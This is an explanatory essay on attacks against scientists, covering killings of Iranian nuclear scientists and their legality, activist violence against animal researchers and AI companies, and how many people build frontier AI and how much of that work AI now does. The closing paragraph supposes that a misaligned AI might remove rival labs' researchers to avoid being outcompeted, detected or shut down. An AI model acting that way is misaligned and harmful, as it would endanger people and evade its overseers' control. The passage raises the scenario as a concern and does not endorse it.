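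After Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian asked how Iran could know that Israel would not attack again during talks. He was mainly objecting to the bombing, and the killing of scientists was a small part of his complaint. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and his Stanford colleague Abbas Milani call the killings morally indefensible. They also describe a subtler loss, arguing that the killings target experts whose international collaboration is needed to reduce nuclear dangers.

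### Reprisals and martyrs

Covert killing gives the attacker deniability, and Tobey thinks this makes retaliation less likely and less severe than after an air strike. In 2011 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the killings of Iranian scientists a crime against humanity but said that Iran "is not going to retaliate". Tobey took this partly as a reminder that Iran could retaliate.

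Iran may have tried to retaliate soon after its scientists were killed. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi, and the blast injured a diplomat's wife. Police found a bomb on another Israeli embassy car in Tbilisi the same day, and the next day an explosion in a Bangkok house exposed a group of Iranians with similar devices. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. The method closely resembled the one used to kill the scientists. However, the attacks also came a day or two after the anniversary of the 2008 assassination of a commander of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, so the scientists' deaths may not have been the only motive.

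Iran has also apparently looked for Israeli scientists to kill. In October 2024 Israel's domestic security service said it had arrested an Israeli man who had agreed to murder a scientist for Iranian handlers. In June 2025 Iranian missiles wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute of Science, south of Tel Aviv. The strike looks like retaliation for the killing of Iranian scientists, but Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during that war and would have fired most of them even if no scientist had died.

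Iran's government has made the dead scientists into public heroes. In 2014 it displayed the wrecked cars of four of them on the grounds of a Tehran museum, as a photograph accompanying the Georgia Tech article shows. Posters of the latest victims were up in Tehran on June 14, 2025, one day after they died. Nobody has shown that honoring them brought more recruits into the nuclear program. Public support for building a bomb seemed to rise after the June war, but Davenport attributes this to a wish to deter further attacks, which people might have even if they had never heard of the scientists.

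### Survivors with skills to sell

According to Fox News, Davenport warned in April 2026 that Iranian nuclear scientists might sell their expertise to states or armed groups that want nuclear weapons. She thought the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market was low at the time but would grow if Iran's government collapsed. The United States had the same worry about Soviet scientists in 1991.

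A scientist who fears assassination has more reason to leave than one who has only lost his salary. He may also find fewer employers, since whoever hires him might attract the same attackers. Threats could therefore push some experts into early retirement and others into secret work for a government that Israel isn't watching. Such secret work might be worse for Israel than if they had stayed in Tehran, where it already knew their names. No public evidence shows that any Iranian weapons expert has taken such a job.

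### Are weapons scientists lawful targets?

In a war, each side may attack the other's soldiers at almost any time, whatever their duties, but may not deliberately attack civilians. Civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", according to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on all states. A physicist in the armed forces is therefore a lawful target, so the dispute is about civilian physicists.

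The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published an influential interpretation of the rule in 2009. It counts an act as direct participation if the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to do so in support of one side. Lawyers disagree most about "directly". The ICRC takes it to mean that the act causes the harm in one step, and gives scientific research and weapons design as examples of work that normally doesn't meet this test.

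Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that on that reading the scientists Israel killed were protected. He cites a 2006 ICRC meeting of legal experts, several of whom insisted that there had been a consensus since World War II that nuclear weapons experts were not direct participants in hostilities, however valuable their work. One doubted that this could hold in extreme cases, such as the atomic scientists of that war. Zwanenburg answers that no individual today matters as much as Oppenheimer did. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), the German legal scholars Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann go further and call the deliberate killing of civilian scientists a war crime.

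Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point who took part in the ICRC's meetings, argues the other side in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), that some scientists may be lawful targets. He has proposed since 2004 that a civilian participates directly in hostilities if his work is indispensable to using force against the enemy. His main analogy is the roadside bomb. Experts with military experience refused to accept that soldiers in Iraq or Afghanistan could attack a man planting a bomb but not the man who had assembled it in a nearby garage. Schmitt also quotes the late Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, who suggested as a rule of thumb that a scientist may well be a lawful target if his government exempts him from military service because he is worth more to the war in his laboratory.

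The analogy is weaker for Iran than for Iraq. Schmitt's argument about roadside bombs relied on the bombs being used soon and close to the factory. Davenport estimated that Iran would have needed months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a missile warhead, and there was no public evidence that it had decided to build either. Schmitt replies that likely future harm is enough, and that possessing a nuclear weapon would in itself restrict what Iran's enemies could do. He thinks whether a scientist may lawfully be attacked depends on how advanced the program is and what that person does in it. He leaned toward the view that the June 2025 attacks were lawful but said he did not have enough facts.

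Israel's legal paper describes the dead in the terms that best suit this argument. It describes some as military scientists in the armed forces. It calls the scientists at SPND direct participants with "exceptional, necessary expertise" who could have had a pivotal effect on the conflict (reprinted in JUSTICE). This wording is close to that of a footnote in the ICRC's guidance, which records the doubts about the atomic scientists of World War II.

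More of the experts the ICRC consulted supported the view that weapons scientists remain civilians. The exception has some basis, but it would require evidence about each person, and the public evidence is much better for scientists like Tehranchi than for the lesser-known victims. Israel killed most of these men at home, so it must also argue that weapons designers are still taking part in hostilities when they are at home.

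The exception can't easily cover the "ranks that could replace them", whom an Israeli security source listed among the targets of the 2026 war. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to that war's targeting rules, says an attacker may not target a country's future political leaders in advance, and may target former ones only if they take part again. If the same reasoning applies to scientists, a doctoral student who might someday design a warhead is a civilian. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst, asked in June 2025 where such killings would stop, and whether Israel would start killing physics students.

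These rules apply to both sides. If Israel may bomb Iranian weapons designers in their homes, Iran may do the same to Israeli and American ones when it is at war with those countries. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, defends Israel's attacks partly by saying that Nazi Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. He is probably right, but few Americans would accept that this would have made the killings lawful.

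### Peacetime killings and families

The exception for direct participation applies only in an armed conflict. Otherwise, human rights law allows a state to kill a person only if it has no other way to stop an imminent threat to life. Killing a professor with a motorcycle bomb on the way to work would be very unlikely to meet that test.

Israel answers that it has been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, partly overt and partly covert. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) makes the same claim about the second war. In June 2025, some outside lawyers also argued in Just Security that an ongoing conflict described events better than self-defense against a future attack. Zwanenburg doubts this because Iran and Israel had exchanged fire in October 2024 but not in the more than six months before June 2025. He thinks that calling this a continuing war would set a very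 low threshold for what counts as one. It would be even harder to show that a war was under way in 2010, when the killings in Tehran had barely begun and Israel was not admitting to them.

A war can be unlawful even if its targets are lawful. The Just Security guide argues that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by attacking Iran in 2026, but that this does not affect whom either side may target.

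Many of the scientists killed in June 2025 died with relatives. A strike on Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber's home on June 13 killed his 17-year-old son. Seddighi Saber survived, but another strike killed him eleven days later. According to a Russian state agency's report, *Israel Targets Iranian Nuclear Scientists Along With Their Families* (2025), an attack on the scientist Mostafa Sadati Armaki also killed his daughters, aged 8 and 15, and his 5-year-old son.

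If the scientist was a civilian, the attack was unlawful regardless of any harm to his family. If he was a lawful target, the attacker must still take all feasible precautions to spare the people around him, and must not attack if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Israel's earlier assassins killed scientists on the street, and the wives of Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh survived the attacks on their husbands' cars. In 2025 Israel bombed homes instead, which made the deaths of wives and children much more likely.

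The legal question therefore depends partly on how much delay the killings could achieve. The military advantage to weigh against a family's deaths would be large if the attacker could expect to set a nuclear weapon back by many years, but very small if a deputy could take over within weeks.

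## Activist violence against researchers

Activists who attack researchers rely almost entirely on fear, which the studies of scientists' early deaths could not measure. They can't kill or capture enough experts to stop a technology, so they try to make many more quit by convincing each one that they might be next, as Mossad did with the German engineers in Cairo. Some researchers did quit, and protesters helped to stop one large laboratory. But in Britain, where activists were fiercest, the number of animal experiments kept rising throughout the campaigns.

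### Kaczynski and his imitators

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician at Berkeley who believed that industrial technology was destroying human freedom, sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives, according to *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

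Ted Kaczynski killed three people, none of them researchers. They were the owner of a computer rental store, an advertising executive, and a timber lobbyist who opened a package addressed to his predecessor. The geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter lost parts of their hands to his bombs in June 1993, two days apart, and both went back to work. John Hauser, a graduate student and Air Force pilot, lost several fingers and had to give up his hope of becoming an astronaut.

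Computing and genetics advanced enormously over those 17 years. Kaczynski's attacks were too few to frighten whole professions, and he went six years, from 1987 to 1993, without a known bombing. He may not have expected the bombs to slow research directly. He wrote that he had to kill people to get his ideas widely read, and in 1995 he promised to stop if a major newspaper published his manifesto. *The Washington Post* published it that September, with the FBI's encouragement. His brother recognized the ideas, and agents arrested Kaczynski the following April. He died in prison in 2023.

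The manifesto had readers in Mexico, where a group calling itself Individualists Tending to the Wild began attacking scientists in 2011, partly because it feared that tiny self-copying machines would escape and consume the living world. In August of that year, its parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology outside Mexico City. One worked on robotics, and the other ran a center that helped companies use new technology. Neither was building anything like the machines the group feared. The group later claimed to have murdered a biotechnology researcher in Cuernavaca, but Mexican investigators had reportedly blamed robbers, so the group's claims are a poor guide to how many people it harmed.

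Universities tightened security after these attacks, but Mexican nanotechnology research continued. In 2010, Swiss police had stopped three activists on their way to bomb an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich. Courts jailed all three, and the laboratory opened the next year.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, Europe's largest contract animal-testing company, tested drugs and other products on about 75,000 animals a year. In 1997 a British television program showed hidden-camera footage of its staff hitting dogs. Two years later, three activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) solely to close the company.

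Animal rights activists forced two businesses that bred animals for laboratories to close. Consort Kennels, a beagle breeder, shut in 1997 after ten months of protests and raids. Hill Grove Farm, Britain's last commercial breeder of cats for laboratories, closed in 1999 after a two-year campaign in which police arrested at least 350 people.

Huntingdon was a much larger company, and most of its staff did not give in. In 2001 masked men beat its managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. He returned to work and ran the company for years. SHAC mostly targeted companies that did business with Huntingdon. Some supporters protested lawfully at many of these companies, while others harassed directors at home and damaged their property.

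Many of those companies gave way. The Royal Bank of Scotland declined to renew Huntingdon's loan of more than £20 million in early 2001. An American investment bank, Stephens, took over the debt but pulled out about a year later. Insurers, auditors and stockbrokers left too. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day its shares were due to start trading.

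Huntingdon survived because the British government helped it. The Bank of England, which almost never serves ordinary companies, became its banker, and the government insured it when no private firm would. Drug companies also kept sending it work, since regulators required animal tests before trials in people. The company's annual revenue roughly doubled between 2001 and 2007.

### Why suppliers gave way before scientists

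A supplier usually had little to lose by dropping a laboratory. For example, a cleaning firm that made a profit of £20,000 a year from a laboratory would lose money by staying if guards for its offices and its directors' homes cost £100,000, even if it thought the laboratory was entirely in the right. A toxicologist who left would give up his salary and perhaps the only work he had trained for. He was also more likely to believe in the work, because he had chosen it.

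Suppliers could also withdraw quietly, since a bank with thousands of business customers does not have to explain why it has dropped one. A scientist who resigns under threat has to tell his colleagues and students, and may feel that he has let them down. For families who bred animals on their farms, quitting meant losing their livelihood, but they had no security department and often no one to share the pressure with. In 2005 a Staffordshire family stopped breeding guinea pigs for research after activists stole the remains of a relative from her grave.

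Losing a supplier stops a laboratory only if nobody replaces it. Huntingdon kept operating after losing one bank after another, much as a program with good deputies can continue after losing a scientist. Pressuring suppliers failed because the government was prepared to act as banker and insurer of last resort, at little cost to itself.

The attacks on suppliers also led to tougher laws. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to threaten people or commit certain other unlawful acts in order to make a company break its contracts with an animal research organization. In 2006 Congress extended its law to cover threats against companies and people connected with animal enterprises. Courts convicted six American SHAC organizers that year, largely over a website that publicized the campaign's targets and encouraged illegal acts. Civil liberties groups objected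 that this came close to punishing speech, but an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009, with one judge partly dissenting.

In May 2007 about 700 police officers raided addresses in England, Amsterdam and Belgium and arrested 32 people linked to Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Seven of its leading members later received prison sentences of between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. The campaign ended in 2014 with Huntingdon still in business. Lawful pressure on suppliers continued, and in 2022 Air France, one of the last big passenger airlines to carry monkeys for research, announced that it would stop.

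### University researchers in California

Activists could reach academic scientists more easily than the staff of a guarded company. At the University of California, Los Angeles, the neurobiologist Dario Ringach stopped his research on monkeys in August 2006 after years of harassment at his home. Weeks earlier, activists had tried to firebomb the house of his colleague Lynn Fairbanks but left the device at an elderly neighbor's door by mistake. Ringach told the activists by email that they had won and asked them to leave his family alone.

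Ringach turned out to be unusual among the researchers who were attacked. In 2007 activists flooded the house of Edythe London, who studied addiction in monkeys, and in 2008 they firebombed it. She kept working and defended her research in the *Los Angeles Times*. In March 2009 arsonists burned the car of another addiction researcher, David Jentsch, and the next month he led a rally of several hundred people in support of animal research. The worst attack came in Santa Cruz in August 2008, when a firebomb filled the home of the biologist David Feldheim with smoke. He escaped from an upper floor with his wife and two small children, and he too continued his research. Ringach remained a neuroscientist and became one of the field's more active public defenders.

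Nobody has counted how many scientists quit because of activists. In a 2011 *Nature* poll of nearly 1,000 biomedical scientists, roughly a quarter said activists had harmed them or someone they knew, but that group includes many who did not quit. No figure would include a student who chose a different field after reading about Feldheim.

California responded to the attacks in 2008 by making it illegal to publish researchers' personal details in order to incite violence against them. No one is publicly known to have been convicted of the Santa Cruz firebombing.

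### Cambridge and Oxford

The campaigns' clearest success against a research project came in Cambridge, where the university wanted to build a large center for brain research on monkeys. Opponents included lawful campaigners and the local council, which refused planning permission. The government overruled the council in November 2003, but the university dropped the plan two months later. The center's estimated cost had risen from £24 million to about £32 million, partly because of the security it would need, and the university called the financial risk unacceptable.

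Protesters stopped the building mainly by making it expensive and uncertain. Cambridge's scientists kept their jobs and continued to use monkeys in their existing laboratories.

The activists then moved to Oxford, which was building a new animal laboratory. In July 2004 the main contractor withdrew, and work stopped for about 16 months. It resumed with government financial help and a contractor whose name the university kept secret. The university also obtained court orders that kept protesters away from the site. The building opened in 2008. Mel Broughton, a leader of the protests, received a ten-year sentence for his part in planting firebombs on college property.

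Oxford had learned from Cambridge's failure, and it also had a public campaign on its side, which Cambridge had lacked. In early 2006 a 16-year-old, Laurie Pycroft, started a group called Pro-Test to support the laboratory, and hundreds of scientists and students marched with him. Researchers who had kept quiet about their work for years found they could defend it in public with few consequences, which probably made the threats less effective.

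### Did Britain do less animal research?

The Home Office publishes the number of scientific procedures on living animals in Great Britain each year, so the campaigns' effect on animal research as a whole is easier to check than the effect of killing or removing scientists on any secret weapons program.

| Year | Procedures (millions) | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2.66 | SHAC's campaign began |
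| 2004 | 2.85 | Cambridge cancelled its laboratory |
| 2007 | 3.20 | Police arrested SHAC's leaders |
| 2013 | 4.12 | Last full year of SHAC's campaign |
| 2015 | 4.14 | |
| 2024 | 2.64 | |

The total number of procedures rose by 55 percent between 1999 and 2013. Most of the increase came from breeding genetically altered mice, which counts as a procedure, so the figures overstate the growth in experiments. But they show no sign that the field was shrinking. Procedures on monkeys, the animals at issue in Cambridge, stayed at roughly 4,000 a year between 2000 and 2008.

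The figures can't show how much faster research would have grown without the attacks, or how much of it drug companies moved abroad, though some executives said at the time that they were considering moving. The total fell by more than a third from its 2015 peak, but this was after the violent campaigns had ended, as laboratories bred fewer mice and used more alternatives to animals. In 2019 the Sanger Institute, a large genetics center near Cambridge, decided to close its animal facility because its scientists needed fewer mice.

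### Attacks on and threats to AI companies

Violence against people in the AI industry is much more recent. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after hearing that a former member of the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt employees, according to a WIRED report quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. No attack followed, and Techdirt reports that a senior member of OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat and that Stop AI itself publicly identified the man, one of its founders, the next day.

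In one of two attacks in April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson on April 6, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Gibson had supported a $500 million data center in his district, and the attacker left a note opposing data centers. Police had not announced an arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

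On April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He was carrying a document that discussed human extinction and threatened Altman, according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a preliminary hearing was set for August 19 and that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

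Threats have been more common than attacks. Ellis, Elinson and Li report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) that San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In one incident, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive's life was in danger. He left without violence, and police made no arrest.

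In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) classed both April attacks as terrorism but found no link between them and no organized campaign. The lack of organization is only partly reassuring, because Kaczynski also worked alone and was not caught for 17 years. But SHAC's pressure on Huntingdon depended on hundreds of people acting over many years, and no similar campaign exists against AI companies.

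Targeting Gibson resembles SHAC's targeting of suppliers. He did not build AI, but he had publicly supported a data center and was far easier to reach than the heads of AI companies. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that online threats most often concerned sabotage of data centers. *Beyond Misuse* offers a reason. When someone loses a job or a benefit because of an automated system, no single person seems to have made the decision, so anger may turn to whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local official or a building.

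### How lawful opponents and the authorities responded

Groups that want to slow AI by lawful means condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to building the most powerful systems, said the suspect had never had a role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous.

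These groups have practical as well as moral reasons to object, because their opponents can use a firebombing to portray every warning about extinction as incitement. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted in Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

Governments and companies have started watching AI's critics more closely. American agencies now use a category called "anti-technology extremism". The journalist Daniel Boguslaw read more than 1,000 pages of their unpublished reports. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, an interview with Hedges, he argues that some of the behavior the reports list as suspicious is what any peaceful protester might do. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance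 system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was building its own system to follow anti-AI activism.

Both *Beyond Misuse* and McCabe warn against treating peaceful opposition as a sign of extremism. They argue that people are more likely to turn to violence when they conclude that elections and protests cannot bring change. McCabe's example is South Africa, where members of the African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961 after the government shot protesters and banned the organization. Britain's experience with animal rights activism mostly supports this argument. The police broke SHAC by prosecuting individuals for blackmail, while ordinary campaigning against animal research remained legal and sometimes succeeded.

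So far the attacks have led AI companies to spend more on security and be somewhat less open. OpenAI, Anthropic and others are spending millions of dollars on protecting their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), and Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products. There is no public evidence that a leading researcher has quit because of the threats, or that any company has cancelled or delayed a model. The companies can pay for guards far more easily than a family farm could, and their investors stand to lose much more by leaving than Huntingdon's bankers did.

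## How many people build frontier AI, and where they work

Most employees of the AI companies that received those threats are recent recruits. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a report on the company's filing to list on the stock market. Its headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year, so at least 63 percent of the staff had been there for less than a year. That total includes all staff, and far fewer people do research on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time.

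### Company headcount

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. By late that year it had 300, and OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. In 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate that OpenAI's staff multiplies by about 2.3 each year, and another that headcount across AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

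Staff counts are less reliable for comparing companies than for tracking one company's growth. The research group Epoch AI compiles them from company statements and press reports, and its *AI companies* explains the method. Epoch tries to count full-time, permanent employees and leaves out part-time data contractors. For companies with large businesses outside AI, such as Google, it counts only the main AI division. The count therefore includes OpenAI's salespeople but may leave out Google salespeople who sell AI products. It also misses some Google employees who work on AI in other divisions. The database covers 11 companies and omits Alibaba, one of China's main AI developers, because too little information is available.

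Market research firms often publish higher numbers than the press reports Epoch uses. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could not explain the difference because these firms do not publish their methods. An OpenAI researcher had cautioned against the higher figures for his company.

### Researchers among the staff

A growing share of these companies' hiring is for jobs outside research. Epoch AI found that sales and similar roles had risen to 31 percent of Anthropic's job openings and 28 percent of OpenAI's. Openings don't reliably show the makeup of current staff, because one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

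Economists estimating how much research labor goes into AI have often had to use total headcount. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collected staff numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek up to 2024, but the data did not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. Its results hold if the ratio between the two groups stays constant. If companies have since hired salespeople faster than researchers, growth in total headcount overstates growth in research staff.

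*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count researchers, and it used their LinkedIn résumés. It found between 801 and 1,900 researchers at Google DeepMind and between 175 and 845 at OpenAI, depending on the method. Two people read 585 résumés and decided which belonged to technical researchers. The team then tested keyword filters and language models against those decisions and applied the best ones to whole companies. The study was designed to find machine learning researchers at consulting firms who could work on AI safety, and it included AI companies as a check on its methods.

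These ranges are wide partly because researchers are rare in most companies. The final classifier recognized 79 percent of the résumés that the human readers had accepted and wrongly accepted 7.4 percent of the rest. The consulting firms had about 3.27 million employees, so that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, while the team's central estimate is that these firms employed only 1,121 researchers. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how rare the team assumed researchers were. When the team applied its consulting-firm assumptions to Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees, the method found nine researchers, a result Schons and colleagues call implausibly low.

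The résumé counts date from the summer of 2025, and the companies are now much larger. If half of the 9,800 people reported at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were researchers or engineers, the two companies would have had about 4,900. Adding Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies would probably bring the worldwide number above 10,000, though nobody has published such a count. The total depends on whether it includes, for example, engineers who keep the training hardware running or contractors who check data.

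### Which countries they work in

Most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in Britain, and France has a smaller developer, Mistral. No public source breaks down frontier research staff by country, so researchers have estimated the split from papers and career histories.

| What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
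| AI papers published in 2025 | about 12% | about 36% |
| Workplaces of authors at a leading AI conference, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Where the same authors took their first degree | 18% | 47% |

The first row comes from *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which also attributes about 10 percent of papers to Indian researchers. It includes papers of every quality, and the American companies at the frontier now publish little of their most important work, so its counts are a poor guide to where frontier models come from.

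The other two rows come from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced the careers of people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. This is closer to a count of people who could do frontier research, but many of the authors were students or professors who had never trained a large model. The data are also four years old and predate most of the hiring described above.

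The difference between the last two rows shows how much the United States has relied on immigration. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites MacroPolo's estimate that 42 percent of top-tier researchers move abroad, and says that the United States attracts the largest share of the elite. That share may be shrinking. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting that draws comparisons with AI, calls the United States' 2024 lead as a destination marginal and increasingly fragile. It notes that DeepSeek reached the frontier with an entirely domestic staff, many of whom had never studied or done research abroad.

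People with AI skills are spread much more widely than frontier researchers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) mapped how workers with AI skills moved between companies in 2022. Seven of the ten most central companies in the American network were technology companies. In Europe, three of the ten were manufacturers, two were in business services, two were in finance, and only one was a technology company. In Southeast Asia, the hubs were technology and finance companies. Europe therefore has many people who apply AI in factories and banks, and some of them could presumably learn to train large models if an employer paid for the hardware.

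### What happened when researchers left

Staff have often left AI companies in large numbers, which gives some idea of how easily a company can replace its people. But those who left kept working in the field, unlike the scientists in the studies of early deaths.

The largest threatened departure came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board gave way, and he returned within a week. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have resumed similar work there after some disruption. OpenAI itself might not have survived. But hardly anyone left, so the episode doesn't show how long a laboratory would need to recover from losing nearly everyone.

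In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, a smaller company, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection had just released a model that it said came close to OpenAI's best, but after the departures it gave up competing at the frontier and began selling services to businesses. Competition from rivals with far more money also contributed to that change. The people Microsoft hired continued building AI products there.

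Larger laboratories have coped better with losing a smaller share of their staff. Several of OpenAI's founders and senior research leaders left in 2024, but that September the company still released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other companies, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but it had done most of the work before the departures, so the release is weak evidence of their effect. OpenAI's position a year later is better evidence, because it was still competitive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter of 2026 relative to OpenAI and others. No one knows how much better OpenAI's models would have been if nobody had left.

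Departures have also created new competitors. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and investors valued it at $965 billion in 2026. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later, so the field ended up with two leading laboratories instead of one.

Some newcomers caught up without many people from the leading companies. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first made o1 available. Livermore's weapons designers took much longer to produce a successful test, even though they could read everything Los Alamos had written. AI researchers can try an idea on a small model in a few days, whereas a failed nuclear test sets designers back months. They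 can also read each other's papers, download models that other companies have released, and study the answers of models that remain private.

People remember these successes more easily than the laboratories that never got far. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes a wave of startups led by former employees of the large companies, many of them working on problems the founders thought their old employers had neglected. It argues that even the smartest approach won't work without billions of dollars. Talented people who leave a large laboratory may be unable to reproduce its work because they have lost access to its hardware. A company that loses staff but keeps its hardware and money has an easier time, since it can hire again.

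### How much of the work AI does

AI systems now do much of the work that employees of these companies did two years ago. According to Anthropic's filing, its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and reviews code, while engineers spend more time directing and checking its work.

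Code volume is a weak measure of research progress, since a model can write ten times as much code as a person to solve the same problem. Anthropic was also describing itself to investors, and in its filing it presents using Claude to build better versions of Claude as a commercial advantage. It has legal reasons not to misstate the numbers, but it chose which ones to emphasize.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led. The models might overrate Claude's contribution, but the same bias would affect both months, so it would not easily explain such a large rise. Also in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal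 of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the company's research priorities.

Neither claim means that research is moving several times faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with Claude writing nearly all the code. Suppose coding takes up 40 percent of a research project's time, and the rest goes to things like deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 64 percent as long, so research moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the pace would rise by only two thirds.

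How much research could speed up also depends on whether AI labor and computing power can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the first, a laboratory could make up for a shortage of researchers with more computing power. In the second, adding either one without the other would achieve little. The second version effectively assumes that laboratories have always run the same number of experiments at the largest scale, and the paper warns that this version's result could be badly wrong if that is false.

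If AI systems matched expert researchers, a company's number of employees would no longer be a useful measure of how much research it can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. Models in a benchmark of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if a day's work takes ten times more or fewer tokens. The calculation assumes that expert systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's and that OpenAI would stop using the hardware to serve its customers. It also leaves out the computing power that so many researchers would need for their experiments.

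## Whether an AI could halt its rivals by removing their researchers

The less an AI company depends on its human researchers, the less anyone gains by removing them. Some people worry that the attacker could be an AI. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would have a reason to keep other companies from building a stronger system, because that system might outcompete it or help people detect it and shut it down. It might try to stop them by removing their experts, as Israel tried to do with Iran's nuclear program.

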